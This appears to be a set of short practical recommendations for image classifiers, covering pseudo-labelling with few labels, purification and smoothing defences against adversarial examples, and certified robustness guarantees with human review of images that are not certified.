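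Someone with few labels and many images should use pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10, this worked well with 4,000 labels and no pre-training. With only about 500 labels, adversarial pre-training should come first, because otherwise most of the pseudo-labels will be wrong. The unlabelled images have to show the right classes, so it is sensible to filter them with a classifier that has a "none of these" class. An encoder trained without labels and then frozen is better when several tasks will share it, or when the classes aren't settled yet.

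When nobody can retrain the classifier, the defence has to go in front of it. DiffPure needs no access to the classifier's weights, but it is only moderately robust, and Talluri cites work that defeated it even when it took a majority vote over purified copies. Denoised smoothing is slower, but it provides a certificate and works even if the classifier returns only a label. It needs thousands of noisy copies per image, so it suits occasional high-stakes decisions better than video. A one-pass purifier is fast enough for video, but the evidence supports it only against transferred examples, so it depends on keeping the purifier's weights secret. If the fixed classifier is already adversarially trained, adding a diffusion purifier will probably make it less robust. Replacing the classifier with a robust one is also worth considering, since a ban on retraining doesn't always rule it out.

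When a guarantee is required, the choice of defence depends on the norm and radius of the changes it must cover. A Lipschitz network certifies small ℓ2 changes in one forward pass, while smoothing certifies larger ones but needs much more computation per image. For ℓ∞ changes, certified training gives useful models at a radius of 2/255, but at 8/255 their clean accuracy is too low for most purposes.

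A certificate on an incoming image means that the original would have received the same answer, right or wrong, provided that the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius. A system can use certificates to decide which images to handle automatically and which to send to a person, as long as the designer has planned for the share of images that will not be certified.
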